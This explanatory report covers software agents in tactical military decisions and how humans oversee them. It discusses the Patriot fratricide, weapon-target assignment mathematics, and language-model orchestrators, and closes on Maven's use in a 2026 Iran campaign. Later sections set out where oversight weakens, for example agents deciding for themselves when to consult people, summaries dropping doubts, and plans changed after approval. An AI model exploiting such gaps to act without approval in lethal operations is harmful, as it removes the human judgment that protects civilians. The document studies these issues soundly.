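# Automated decision-making agents in tactical military operations and the question of human oversight

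## Tactical decisions, software agents and the forms of human oversight

Armed forces use software to help decide what their units, sensors and weapons do in combat, and sometimes to carry out those decisions. Much of the newer software consists of agents, which are programs that receive a goal from a commander and work out their own steps towards it, often in groups that divide the work. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people set those goals, check what the software proposes, stop it when it errs and answer for the result. Soldiers, engineers, lawyers and diplomats disagree about how much oversight is needed and when people should exercise it.

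In a hypothetical case, an air-defence officer guarding an airfield beside a town has three interceptor missiles left. Radar shows two objects approaching. One is fast and high, heading for the runway. The other is slow and low, will pass over the town, and does not reply to the radio query that friendly and civilian aircraft normally answer. The officer has about forty seconds to decide. The officer could fire two interceptors at the fast object and one at the slow one, or fire one at each and keep the third in reserve. But the slow object may be a light aircraft with a broken transponder, in which case the officer should not fire at it. Software can score these options from hit probabilities and the value of what lies below, but the scores are of little use until the officer or the software has decided what the slow object is.

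*TEWA decision support*, a review of research on threat evaluation and weapon assignment in air defence, separates a target's capability to do damage from its intent. Capability is fairly straightforward to assess from facts such as the target's weapons and its distance from the place being defended. Intent is often harder to assess because the judgement can be very subjective.

The officer faces a tactical decision, a choice about what particular units, sensors or weapons do in a battle or engagement, on a timescale of seconds to days. Anything the officer can assign to a task, such as an interceptor, a radar or a crew, is an asset. An operational decision concerns a whole campaign, for instance which towns in a region get an air-defence battery this month. A strategic decision concerns whether a state fights and what for. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos,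 El Alami and Rawat, 2024) similarly distinguishes a nation's freedom to choose its broad security goals from a single unit's freedom to act within one mission. Decisions at one level can affect the others, as when an interceptor hits an airliner, a tactical error with strategic consequences.

### Command, control and the decision cycle

"Command" and "control" name different activities, although military writers run the terms together. *Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006) uses "command" to mean setting the intent, roles and rules under which a force starts out. Those conditions then change with the situation, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) uses "control" to mean adjusting them. For example, the officer's superior would exercise command by ordering the officer to keep the runway open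 until dawn, accept damage to the fuel depot if necessary, and fire on nothing that answers the civilian code. The officer would exercise control by freeing the interceptor assigned to the slow object for another target when the object turns away.

*The Nature of Command and Control*, US Marine Corps doctrine from 1996, describes control in a less top-down way, as feedback. Information about the gap between the goal and the actual situation flows back to the commander, who adjusts. The doctrine accepts that some command and control, such as steering a missile in flight, happens too fast for anyone but a computer, but it reserves devising tactics for skilled people. Most of the dispute about agents concerns cases somewhere between these two, including that of the officer with forty seconds.

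Alberts and Hayes add that a commander's intent must include a position on risk. The commander can leave that position unstated only if training and doctrine have already supplied it and the situation is normal. Software lacks the training a lieutenant would have and has only what its designers put into it, so a commander who gives it a goal must either specify which losses are acceptable or leave that decision to the designers' defaults.

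The best-known model of combat decision-making is the observe-orient-decide-act cycle of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. A fighter observes, interprets the observation in light of experience, decides, acts and starts again, and the side that completes the cycle faster gains an advantage. This is a large part of automation's appeal to armed forces. But Richard and colleagues point out that the cycle follows a single decision-maker and leaves out who must authorise what, how levels of command deal with one another and who holds which information. Agents change all of these. An agent that picks which sensors to query shapes what the officer can decide, even if nobody meant to give it a part in the decision.

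### Agents and organisations of agents

Computer scientists have never agreed on what an agent is. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, offered a deliberately weak definition with four marks, and Richard and colleagues still build on it:

- **Autonomy:** the program operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state.
- **Reactivity:** it perceives its surroundings and responds in good time to changes in them.
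- **Pro-activeness:** it takes the initiative towards a goal and does more than respond to events.
- **Social ability:** it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people.

A program that monitors the sky for the officer could have all four marks of a software agent. It would keep its own list of objects without anyone typing them in, and revise the list when the slow object changes course. Because its goal is to identify everything within fifty kilometres, it would turn a second radar on that object without waiting for a request, then send the result to another program that keeps count of the interceptors.

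An agent in this sense does not need a mind. Wooldridge and Jennings note that a light switch could consistently be described as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. That description is useless because everybody already understands the switch. For complicated software, talk of goals is a convenient shorthand for predicting behaviour, and this report uses it only in that sense.

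Current agents differ from older military automation mainly in their pro-activeness, since the operator sets an objective but leaves the method to the agent. Richard and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, and the systems they discuss have a considerable degree of it. In these systems, a general-purpose AI model interprets the situation and chooses actions, while the surrounding software provides memory, tools and a way to hand work to other agents. In June 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) launched Agent Network, a capability of this kind whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options.

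When several agents work together, how they are organised matters as much as how good each one is. *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) defines the organisation of such a system as the roles, relationships and authority structures that govern its behaviour. This includes rules for sharing information and tasks. For the officer, one agent might merge the radar data, another estimate the threat and another keep track of missiles and crews. An orchestrator is the agent above them that splits a goal into tasks, assigns these to the other agents and combines their results.

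This is a hierarchy, in which data travels up and instructions travel down. Any army would recognise this structure and its weaknesses. Horling and Lesser warn that a failure at the top can spread through the whole structure, and that summaries lose necessary detail on their way up. For example, if the radar agent reports "probably a drone, poor signal" and the orchestrator shortens this to "drone", the officer doesn't learn that the identification is uncertain, even though each agent has done roughly its job.

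### Four functions that designers can automate separately

Two air-defence systems may both be called "automated" yet leave very different work to the crew. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual way to distinguish them. It divides the work into four functions, each of which designers can automate separately and to a different extent.

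| Function | What the software does in the example | What remains for the officer if automation covers this row and those above it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Points the radar and records both objects | Working out what they are, choosing a response, firing |
| Analysing information | Labels the fast object a ballistic missile and predicts where it will land | Choosing a response, firing |
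| Choosing an action | Selects two interceptors for the fast object and one for the slow one | Accepting, changing or rejecting the selection, then firing |
| Carrying out the action | Launches and steers the interceptors | Watching, and aborting if there is time |

Designers need not automate the functions in the order the table lists them. Interceptors steered themselves long before any software proposed where to send them, so the last function was partly automated while people still made all the choices. Automating an early function also affects the later ones. If the software labels the slow object hostile and the officer then fires by hand, the officer has made the choice but relied on the software's classification. Parasuraman and colleagues argue more generally that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. An officer who no longer classifies radar tracks must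 instead judge whether the machine has classified them correctly.

### In, on and out of the loop

A separate set of terms describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system doesn't act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting for approval, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the particular action, because the design doesn't allow it or because events move too fast.

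The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system offers two of these arrangements with the same radar and missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist around the system and maps it onto Boyd's cycle. The radar detects and classifies an object, and people add outside information and apply the rules of engagement. The two modes differ at the "decide" step. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it.

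Crews can lose track of which form of oversight they are operating under. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado. Commanders wanted a second look before any further shot, so they had units put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic-missile track, and the tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the units below were in automatic mode, the system fired once a launcher was ready. With no ballistic missile there, the interceptor hit and destroyed a US Navy F-18. The standby procedure had put a person back in the loop by requiring an order before any launch, but the director did not realise that ordering the launchers to ready approved firing.

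Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. The loop terms describe how a system connects its operator to its weapons, but not whether the operator understands the situation or is subject to automation bias, which researchers have studied in experiments. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine fails to report. Diplomats and campaigners who find the loop terms inadequate for this reason call for meaningful human control, which means that people should have enough understanding, time and power to direct each use of force and answer for it.

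People can also exercise control beforehand by setting a mission envelope, which states the limits of place, time, target type and conditions within which a system may act. The officer might allow automatic fire only until dawn and only at objects on a ballistic path within twenty kilometres. Whether that is safe depends on the grounds for believing the system will stay inside the limits. Engineers set out these grounds in an assurance case, which consists of a claim that the system is fit for use, the evidence for the claim, and the argument connecting the two.

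### Similar software, different rules

The same code for ranking options can be used in a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon. If the program that selected two interceptors for one object and one for the other sends its output to a screen with an "approve" button, it is a decision-support system, software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. If the output goes directly to the launchers, the result is an autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets without further human action after someone activates it.

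The rules differ because their drafters based them on what a weapon does after activation. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive requires no such approval for software that only advises a person, or for software that performs target nomination, which means proposing a particular object or person for attack before anyone approves it. Yet a nomination may do more than the later approval to determine who is attacked.

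The difference is sensible because a person who makes the decision can refuse, and existing law already binds that person. But the legal categories do not settle how much the ability to refuse matters when the officer has forty seconds and no other source of information.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out the law of armed conflict's rules on attacks. These rules cover violence in defence as well as in offence, so they also apply to the officer at the airfield.

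- **Distinction:** those who fight must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and direct attacks only at the former.
- **Proportionality:** they must not attack where they expect incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions:** they must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify a target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

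For the officer, distinction depends on whether the slow object is a light aircraft, proportionality on what the wreckage would do to the town, and precautions on whether there is time to repeat the radio query. The law sets no numerical threshold for "excessive" harm or "feasible" precautions, so people have to judge both, either at the time or earlier, when they decide what the software may do.

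Views on who should decide, and when, fall into three camps. The first would give machines more of the decision wherever they prove faster and more accurate than people, arguing that slow or mistaken human decisions also kill. The second insists that a person decide every use of force, with enough time and understanding to refuse. The third would have people exercise most of their control before the fighting starts, by setting limits for the mission and testing the system against them, and then let the system act within those limits.

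## How an organisation of agents turns a commander's goal into proposed orders

Suppose the airfield officer's superior orders an organisation of agents to keep the runway open until dawn, accept damage to the fuel depot if necessary, and fire on nothing that answers the civilian code. By the time the officer sees a recommendation and an "approve" button, the software has already selected the relevant reports, estimated what the objects are, derived tasks from the order and identified the assets that can carry them out.

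In the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers built software for each of these steps using rules and plans that people wrote in advance, so none of the steps requires a language model.

### Reports become beliefs

An organisation of agents has to track its own side as well as the enemy. IMMACCS, an experimental command system for the US Marine Corps, automatically received position reports from satellite-navigation devices that units carried. The software created a "sentinel" agent for each unit that logged in (Pohl, Wood and Pohl, *IMMACCS*, 2000). The sentinel looked up the unit's likely weapons and warned the unit if an enemy came within 300 metres or if anyone requested fire on a target within that distance. Other agents tracked fuel and water or watched for chemical weapons. All the agents used one shared store of data on units, roads and buildings, and subscribed to updates relevant to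 their tasks.

The volume of reports makes filtering unavoidable. SRI International, a Californian research institute, built an "execution assistant" to help US Army small units follow a plan in progress. One of its agents, the Watchman, discards unimportant reports. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2011) describes a simulated battle in which the Watchman received more than 45,000 events in 90 minutes and passed on 13,000. A person can change the filter's rules, but no one will review the other 32,000 events during a battle.

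The assistant's agents followed the belief-desire-intention design. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) traces this to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people as planners, which Rao and Georgeff later turned into a formal logic. Such an agent keeps three kinds of record:

- **Beliefs:** what it has stored as true, such as "the slow object has not answered the radio query".
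- **Desires:** outcomes it could work towards, such as "every object within fifty kilometres has an identity".
- **Intentions:** plans it has adopted and is carrying out, such as "turn the second radar on the slow object".

The agent runs in a cycle. It updates its beliefs from new reports, selects the desires that are now relevant, chooses a plan whose conditions hold, and carries out the next step. Its intentions give it some persistence. If it reconsidered everything at each radar sweep, it would never finish turning the radar, but it must sometimes reconsider or it would keep the radar on an object that had already landed.

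*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) identifies the controls in this design. An adoption filter, which can include human approval, determines when a candidate goal becomes an intention. A monitor then checks whether the situation still supports the intention, and a separate policy sets how often the agent reconsiders. The software could, for example, be free to adopt the intention to turn a radar but need an officer's keypress before adopting the intention to launch.

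People also influence the software's conclusions before any object appears. Das (2019), in *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents*, built agents of this type for a simulated air defence that ran without human intervention. The agents ranked threats by range, speed, altitude, angle of approach, type and apparent intent. A user set a "conflict level" from 0 (peacetime) to 1 (full-scale war), which affected how the software classified intent. If an officer left last week's setting in place, it would affect how the agents ranked the slow object.

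### From one order to many tasks

A planning agent has to split a commander's goal, such as "keep the runway open until dawn", into tasks that individual radars, launchers and other assets can perform: identify whatever approaches, stop what is hostile, and keep enough interceptors for the rest of the night. It also has to sequence these tasks, since identification must come before any decision to fire.

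In the older systems, people wrote these breakdowns by hand. Wilkins and colleagues worked from Army field manuals, listed 62 types of mission and programmed 37 of them, each with its own checks. Even the definition of a squad's location depended on its mission. If ten soldiers are strung out around a bend in a road, the average of their positions is a point where nobody is standing. One soldier at the objective is enough to observe a valley, but an attack may need all ten. A commander who reads "squad in position" relies on the designers having picked the right test for that mission.

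The instruction to fire on nothing that answers the civilian code is different, because it is a limit on every task rather than a task itself. The Coalition Agents Experiment (CoAX), an international project under the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, treated such limits as separate "policies". Allsopp, Beautement and colleagues explain in *Coalition Agents Experiment* (2002) that a policy restricts what an agent may do without telling it how to do its job, and that it applies even to a faulty or malicious agent. In their demonstration, set in a fictional African country, an agent belonging to an untrustworthy coalition partner tried to deprive the other agents of computing power. A guard program detected this and reduced the agent's share, and an operator could reduce it further by hand.

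Policies are a good place for people to intervene, because operators can often change them without rewriting the agents. But the software can enforce only what it can check, such as whether an object has answered the civilian code. The officer is dealing with an object that has not answered but may still be civilian, and the software cannot check whether it is civilian in the same way.

### Matching assets to missions

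Most of the officer's equipment cannot complete the task "identify the slow object within twenty seconds". The main radar measures only position and speed, which are not enough to show whether the object is a light aircraft. A drone with a camera could show this, but it is three minutes away. The camera on the control tower could do so now, but it is pointed at the perimeter road.

Software that matches sensors to missions first discards any sensor that cannot supply the right kind of information in time. It then compares what each remaining sensor would add to one mission with what another mission would lose. Moving the tower camera means deciding that the object matters more than the road for the next twenty seconds. The software decides this using priorities that somebody entered earlier. An officer could also lock the camera to the road, which would remove it from the comparison.

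A Dutch system called RACAS did the same for aircraft and artillery. *Time-critical allocation of tactical air resources to targets* (van de Vijver, 1999) describes how one agent dealt with the human planner, another held the military knowledge and a third searched for good plans. The knowledge agent allowed an asset to be paired with a target only if the target was in range, the asset carried a weapon that could damage it, and other assets had not already covered it. To score a plan, the agent multiplied the expected damage to each target by that target's priority and added up the results.

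The designers made the search a separate agent so that they could reuse it elsewhere, swap in other search methods and run it on a more powerful computer. The search could not try every plan. With 84 assets and 20 targets, each asset can go to any target or stay unused, which gives 21^84 combinations, a number with 112 digits. RACAS used simulated annealing, which started from a random plan, moved one asset to a different target, and kept the change if the score rose. It sometimes kept a worse plan to avoid getting stuck, but less often as the search went on. The planner could ask for the best plan so far at any time.

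In tests on a 1990s workstation, the first plan always appeared in under a second but was usually poor. For 12 assets and 10 targets, the software reached 88% of the benchmark score within a minute. For 84 assets and 20 targets, it started at 13% and reached 56% after a minute and 96% after ten. The benchmark was the best plan found in at least an hour and a half of searching, though better plans may exist. On a large problem, RACAS could therefore give a staff officer a good draft in ten minutes, but not in forty seconds. Military experts who saw demonstrations, including one at a Dutch army exercise in 1998, liked the software. But van de Vijver reports no operational validation, and the military models were simplified because the project could not use classified data.

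### Three interceptors and two threats

When the assets are weapons and the tasks are incoming threats, matching has a standard mathematical form called the weapon-target assignment problem. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, write it as follows:

$$\min_{x}\ \sum_{j=1}^{N} V_j \prod_{i=1}^{M} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{N} x_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad x_{ij} \in \{0,1\}$$

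- $N$ is the number of threats, and $j$ labels each one.
- $M$ is the number of interceptors, and $i$ labels each one.
- $V_j$ is the value attached to threat $j$, which here means what the defender loses if it gets through.
- $p_{ij}$ is the probability that interceptor $i$ destroys threat $j$.
- $x_{ij}$ is 1 if interceptor $i$ goes to threat $j$, and 0 if it does not.

The product gives the probability that a threat survives everything fired at it, if one interceptor's miss does not make another's more likely. Multiplying this probability by the threat's value and adding up the results for all threats gives the expected loss. The constraint requires each interceptor to be used exactly once.

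Let threat A be the fast object heading for the runway, with a value of 10, and threat B the slow object over the town, with a value of 6. The officer's three interceptors have these chances of a hit:

| Interceptor | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

There are eight ways to assign them. These are the two best:

- **1 and 2 at A, 3 at B:** 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.60
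- **1 at A, 2 and 3 at B:** 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 2.72

The software recommends sending two interceptors at the fast object. If someone raises B's value from 6 to 7, the expected losses become 2.90 and 2.84, and the software recommends sending two at the slow object instead, even though the missiles and radar tracks are the same. The person who set the values therefore shaped the decision before the officer had a recommendation to approve.

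A mistaken hit probability can have the same effect. If B's value stays at 6 but interceptor 3's chance of hitting B drops from 0.70 to 0.65, the expected losses are again 2.90 and 2.84. A screen that showed both plans and their scores would serve the officer better, because the officer could see that the plans are nearly tied.

The formula also leaves out two of the officer's options. One is to keep an interceptor in reserve, which the constraint forbids. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) allows a weapon to go unused and adds a penalty for each one fired. In the example, holding interceptor 2 back raises the expected loss from 2.6 to 3.8, so the software would recommend keeping it in reserve only if someone had set the penalty for firing it above 1.2.

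The other missing option is to leave B, the slow object, alone because it may be a light aircraft. Halving B's value to reflect this doubt is not enough, because the best plan still sends interceptor 3 at it. The formula can count a shot at B as wasteful but not as harmful. To spare B, someone has to remove it from the list of threats or add a penalty for destroying a civilian aircraft, and they cannot decide whether to do so from hit probabilities.

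The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. Pytlak and colleagues write that solving the formula in its direct form for 200 weapons and 200 targets takes several tens of minutes or more, though recent reformulations handle over 10,000 of each. Because new threats keep arriving, the Pytlak method plans several stages ahead, carries out the first, and then solves the problem again with updated information. A recommendation may therefore change while the officer is still reading it.

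### Sharing out tasks by auction

A central solver needs every probability in one place, which is awkward when jamming cuts links or when each launcher has the best information about its own condition. In the contract-net method, one agent instead announces a task, others reply with bids, and the first agent awards the task to the best bidder. The winner reports back when it finishes or fails, and may in turn invite bids on parts of the task.

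In an auction the bids are numbers. Suppose an agent for each interceptor bids the amount by which it would reduce the expected loss, with B's value back at 6:

1. Interceptor 1 offers a reduction of 8 against A, the highest bid, and gets the task.
2. Interceptor 3 offers 4.2 against B and gets that one.
3. Interceptor 2 can now remove another 1.2 from A's expected loss or 1.08 from B's, so it goes to A.

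This is the 2.60 plan, and no agent had to compare all eight possibilities.

Awarding tasks one at a time can also produce a very poor assignment. For example, two threats, A and B, might be worth 10 each. Interceptor 1 hits A with probability 0.9 and B with 0.8, while interceptor 2 hits A with probability 0.8 but B with only 0.1. The auction assigns interceptor 1 to A because that is the largest single saving, which leaves interceptor 2 for B and makes the total expected loss 10. Swapping them would reduce it to 4. People can intervene by deciding what counts as a good bid, by limiting who may bid, or by making certain awards themselves.

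### Conflicts and orders

Plans that look fine separately may conflict. In CoAX, after planners revised an air mission, an agent compared it with the plans of other headquarters and suggested ways to remove the conflicts. Operators then adjusted the plans until no conflicts remained. The demonstration connected a British air-planning program with an American airlift planner for the first time, but the two programs defined "mission" differently. The American program accepted any collection of flights, while the British one required each mission to return to its starting point, so some American missions had no complete equivalent on the British map.

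In a scripted scenario, Allsopp and colleagues showed that dissimilar systems could exchange plans and that policies could restrain a misbehaving agent. They did not measure whether commanders made better decisions.

Agents can also settle conflicts among themselves. *Autonomous Planning for Surface Engagement using a Multi-Agent System* (2020) describes Dutch naval software in which separate agents manage a ship's sensors, weapons and movement, and negotiate when they need the same resource. Its designers tried it in one example scenario, an escort mission. The crew makes the final decision, choosing from options that the software presents without unnecessary detail. This saves time, but the software might leave out something a captain may well want to know, such as that the best firing position required turning the radar away from another threat.

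The agents' output may be a suggestion, a request or an order, and the difference between them can be small. When a Marine unit called for fire, an IMMACCS agent chose a weapon that was available, could reach the target and complied with the rules of engagement. It also checked the trajectory against friendly forces, civilians and buildings. A second agent raised an alert if the target was on or near a building designated off-limits. A third watched for enemy air-defence systems and alerted people when it detected one. If the system was active, the agent also automatically wrote and submitted a call for fire, a function the exercise commander had asked for.

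A call for fire is a request, so this agent did not fire anything, but it went beyond reporting a target to nominating one. The Marines used IMMACCS as their command system in an urban exercise in California in March 1999 and tried it again in a live-fire experiment a year later. Pohl and colleagues give no figures for how often its alerts or weapon choices were right.

### Watching the plan and interrupting people

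Once a plan is under way, the software compares events with the plan's predictions. If it reported every difference, its users would soon switch it off. Wilkins and colleagues cite a children's intensive-care unit in which 86% of alarms were false. Their execution assistant therefore distinguishes the value of information from the value of an alert. Information is valuable if it could affect a decision, but an alert about it may still be worth little if the user already knows or is busy with something more urgent.

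The assistant turned this into settings that users could change and that determined when a person had the chance to intervene. By default, a unit counted as late after 30 seconds and as out of position beyond 150 metres. The software held back repeat alerts for 90 or 120 seconds, and after 12 minutes it treated the user as possibly having forgotten.

In the 90-minute simulated battle, the battalion's copy of the assistant issued 73 alerts. The developers and their military advisers judged that fewer than 10% of the alerts were not worth issuing and that the assistant had missed no important situation. Alerts arrived within two seconds, against a requirement of five. These results are encouraging, but they come from a simulator, and the system's developers helped grade the alerts. The assistant monitored only time and location, so it would not have warned that a mission was failing because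 of casualties.

Wilkins and colleagues explain that they left replanning to the user because users did not want to hand over decisions to a machine, and because software whose mistakes can kill must first be shown to be robust. Yet they reused the same framework for small teams of robot vehicles, whose agents revised their own plans. The first version took about one person-week to adapt, and the monitoring software needed little modification to direct a robot instead of advising a person.

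### What language models change

An older agent could pursue only the goals that someone had coded or trained into it. Davidovic (2026) points out in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that such a system could raise an alert when something crossed a perimeter, but a commander could not tell it mid-operation to start looking for a hostage. An agent built on a language model can follow that instruction when it is given in an ordinary sentence. It might then search several camera feeds for the colour of the hostage's clothing.

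Richard and colleagues describe a generic architecture for such agents in which the orchestrator repeatedly calls a language model to choose the next step and can hand parts of the job to subagents. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a central planner draws up a chart of subtasks and subagents act only when called. A person can inspect the chart before anything runs, but if the orchestrator can change it later, the plan that runs may differ from the one the person saw.

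In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, separate subagents work on supplies, strike options and intelligence collection, and the orchestrator combines their answers into courses of action. In two others, subagents report in prose summaries. Subagents can use prose to express doubts that the system's designers provided no field for, but a doubt can also be left out of a summary without producing an error message.

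Agents retain their memory across shifts, so an incoming watch officer gets a current picture of the situation instead of a hurried briefing. Davidovic gives the example of an agent that rated a sector as low-threat, then raised the rating because new radar data resembled the build-up to an earlier ambush. The officer taking over gets the new rating but may never have seen the evidence behind it.

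RACAS worked from a list of assets it received at the start. A language-model agent may choose which sensor or database to consult next as it runs, and may gain access to new ones after it enters service.

**Loosely stated goals.** In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit helped launch a prize challenge for software that takes plain-language orders for fleets of autonomous vehicles. One sample order tells the vehicles to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The designers of IMMACCS would have had to define "threat" beforehand, whereas a language model interprets the word when it processes the order and may interpret it differently the next time.

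The new designs therefore cover far more situations but are harder to predict. Davidovic describes a radar that measures a vehicle's speed at 45 miles per hour and a camera that measures 38. A language model could recognise from context that both are tracking the same vehicle, whereas an older system would need a rule written for that pair of sensors. The older systems had some randomness too, but within tighter bounds. RACAS searched at random, but every pairing it proposed had passed the same three checks, and the execution assistant gave nearly the same number of alerts each time it ran. A language-model agent uses each output as the input for its next step, so small variations can build up, which also makes the system hard to test.

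Some designs combine belief-desire-intention agents with language models. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes an agent whose beliefs and plan conditions are written as ordinary sentences. A language model checks whether the beliefs satisfy a plan's conditions, and the rest of the agent's reasoning cycle keeps its usual structure.

People can still intervene at every step, but a language model changes what they are intervening in:

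| Step | Where a person can intervene | What a language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring assets | Setting what the filter discards | The agent also chooses which sources to query |
| Updating beliefs | Correcting an identification or a setting such as the conflict level | Beliefs may be prose, or memories from an earlier shift |
| Splitting the goal | Editing the tasks and policies | The orchestrator writes the tasks and may rewrite them |
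| Matching assets to tasks | Setting values and costs, or locking an asset to a task | The model may infer priorities from the wording of an order |
| Resolving conflicts | Choosing between clashing plans | The orchestrator may smooth over a clash in its summary |
| Proposing or issuing orders | Approving, changing or refusing | The model may also write the explanation that the person relies on |
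| Watching and replanning | Setting the triggers, or halting the plan | Subgoals may change without a preset trigger |
| Alerting a person | Setting the thresholds | The model may judge when to ask |

The last row is the most troubling for oversight. Davidovic notes that in the older designs, people fixed the points at which the software had to consult someone. When a language model runs the process, it decides when to consult someone, and it may even be left to interpret any written rule about when to do so.

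One remedy is to place the check outside the model's discretion. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, do this in a design for the Brazilian armed forces. An orchestrator splits a request among specialised agents, each with access to a limited set of tools and data. Any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems must pass through a human-approval gate. Permissions also depend on the level of use:

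- **Administrative:** agents may search non-sensitive records and write reports.
- **Strategic:** they may analyse consolidated intelligence and produce scenarios.
- **Operational:** they may propose courses of action for a commander's approval.
- **Tactical:** they may read live sensor data, but only to give alerts and suggestions.

The design excludes autonomous attacks. It is still a concept, and Braga and colleagues propose to test a future prototype partly by measuring how often people override it and how long they take to approve its proposals.

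A gate of this kind can stop an order that nobody has approved, but by itself it doesn't show the officer that B's value was 7 and that 6 would have reversed the recommendation. Braga and colleagues also require each recommendation to have a justification that people can trace to its data sources. This would help the officer if the justification included the values people typed in as well as the radar tracks.

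## What armed forces now delegate, and to which systems

The Brazilian design has not been built. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for finding targets and planning strikes, is one of the best-documented systems that armed forces already use to choose targets. It is a decision-support system, so a person formally orders each strike, but software now does much of the work before that order.

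### Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee that analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days searching the feeds for small anomalies. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data-analysis company Palantir took its place and has been the main contractor since.

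Much of what is public about the platform appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS drew on public demonstrations, a recent book, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds details from officials' speeches. Together they describe a process with six steps:

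1. Maven collects data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted communications and friendly units. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly.
2. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, mark possible targets with yellow boxes. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels.
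3. Commanders can ask for a list of targets of a certain type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders. The software ranks the list by strategic importance.
4. An algorithm proposes and ranks the assets that could strike a chosen target. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, and the software can also suggest munitions and directions of attack.
5. The user orders the strike in the same interface and watches its effects through sensor feeds.
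6. The software reviews damage reports and can produce a new target list within minutes.

The fourth step is the matching problem that RACAS, the Dutch planning software, tackled in the 1990s. A Maven user sees several ranked options, but CSIS does not list expected harm to civilians among the criteria for comparing them. Maven does display information about where civilians are, so the user presumably has to weigh that harm.

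Maven also gets information to commanders faster. Stanley said in September 2026 that they used to wait hours for new satellite images and now receive them in minutes with targets already marked, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

**Language models.** Palantir has added several tools that run on large language models. Maven Threads analyses documents that users upload, and Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that have access to an organisation's information and tools. Maven Logic lets users build and test functions that call a language model, without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent.

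Anthropic's model Claude powered these tools until the company and the Pentagon disagreed in 2026 over what the military could use the model for. The Pentagon has since announced, in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, that eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, will provide AI on its classified networks.

**Use in the war with Iran.** The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets. Stanley testified that Maven and a companion data platform enabled "upwards of 13,000" strikes. The White House described all the targets as legitimate and military, but news organisations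 documented destroyed civilian sites, including a school in Minab.

On average, that is one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about one every four minutes over the whole period. These averages don't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many officers work at once and planners can prepare strikes weeks ahead. Maven's contribution to each strike is also unclear. It may have found some of the targets and merely displayed others that analysts had listed before the war. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* cites a *Washington Post* report that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets and gave their precise locations.

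Official claims about speed are similarly hard to interpret. Stanley told Congress that Maven and its companion platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". A few paragraphs later, he said that the time to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. He may have been measuring different things, but he gave no data for either claim.

Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 for May 2026, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months, but Stanley told Congress that month that there were over 50,000. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that the number had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). These counts are rough and include people who use Maven for logistics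 or budgets but never for strikes.

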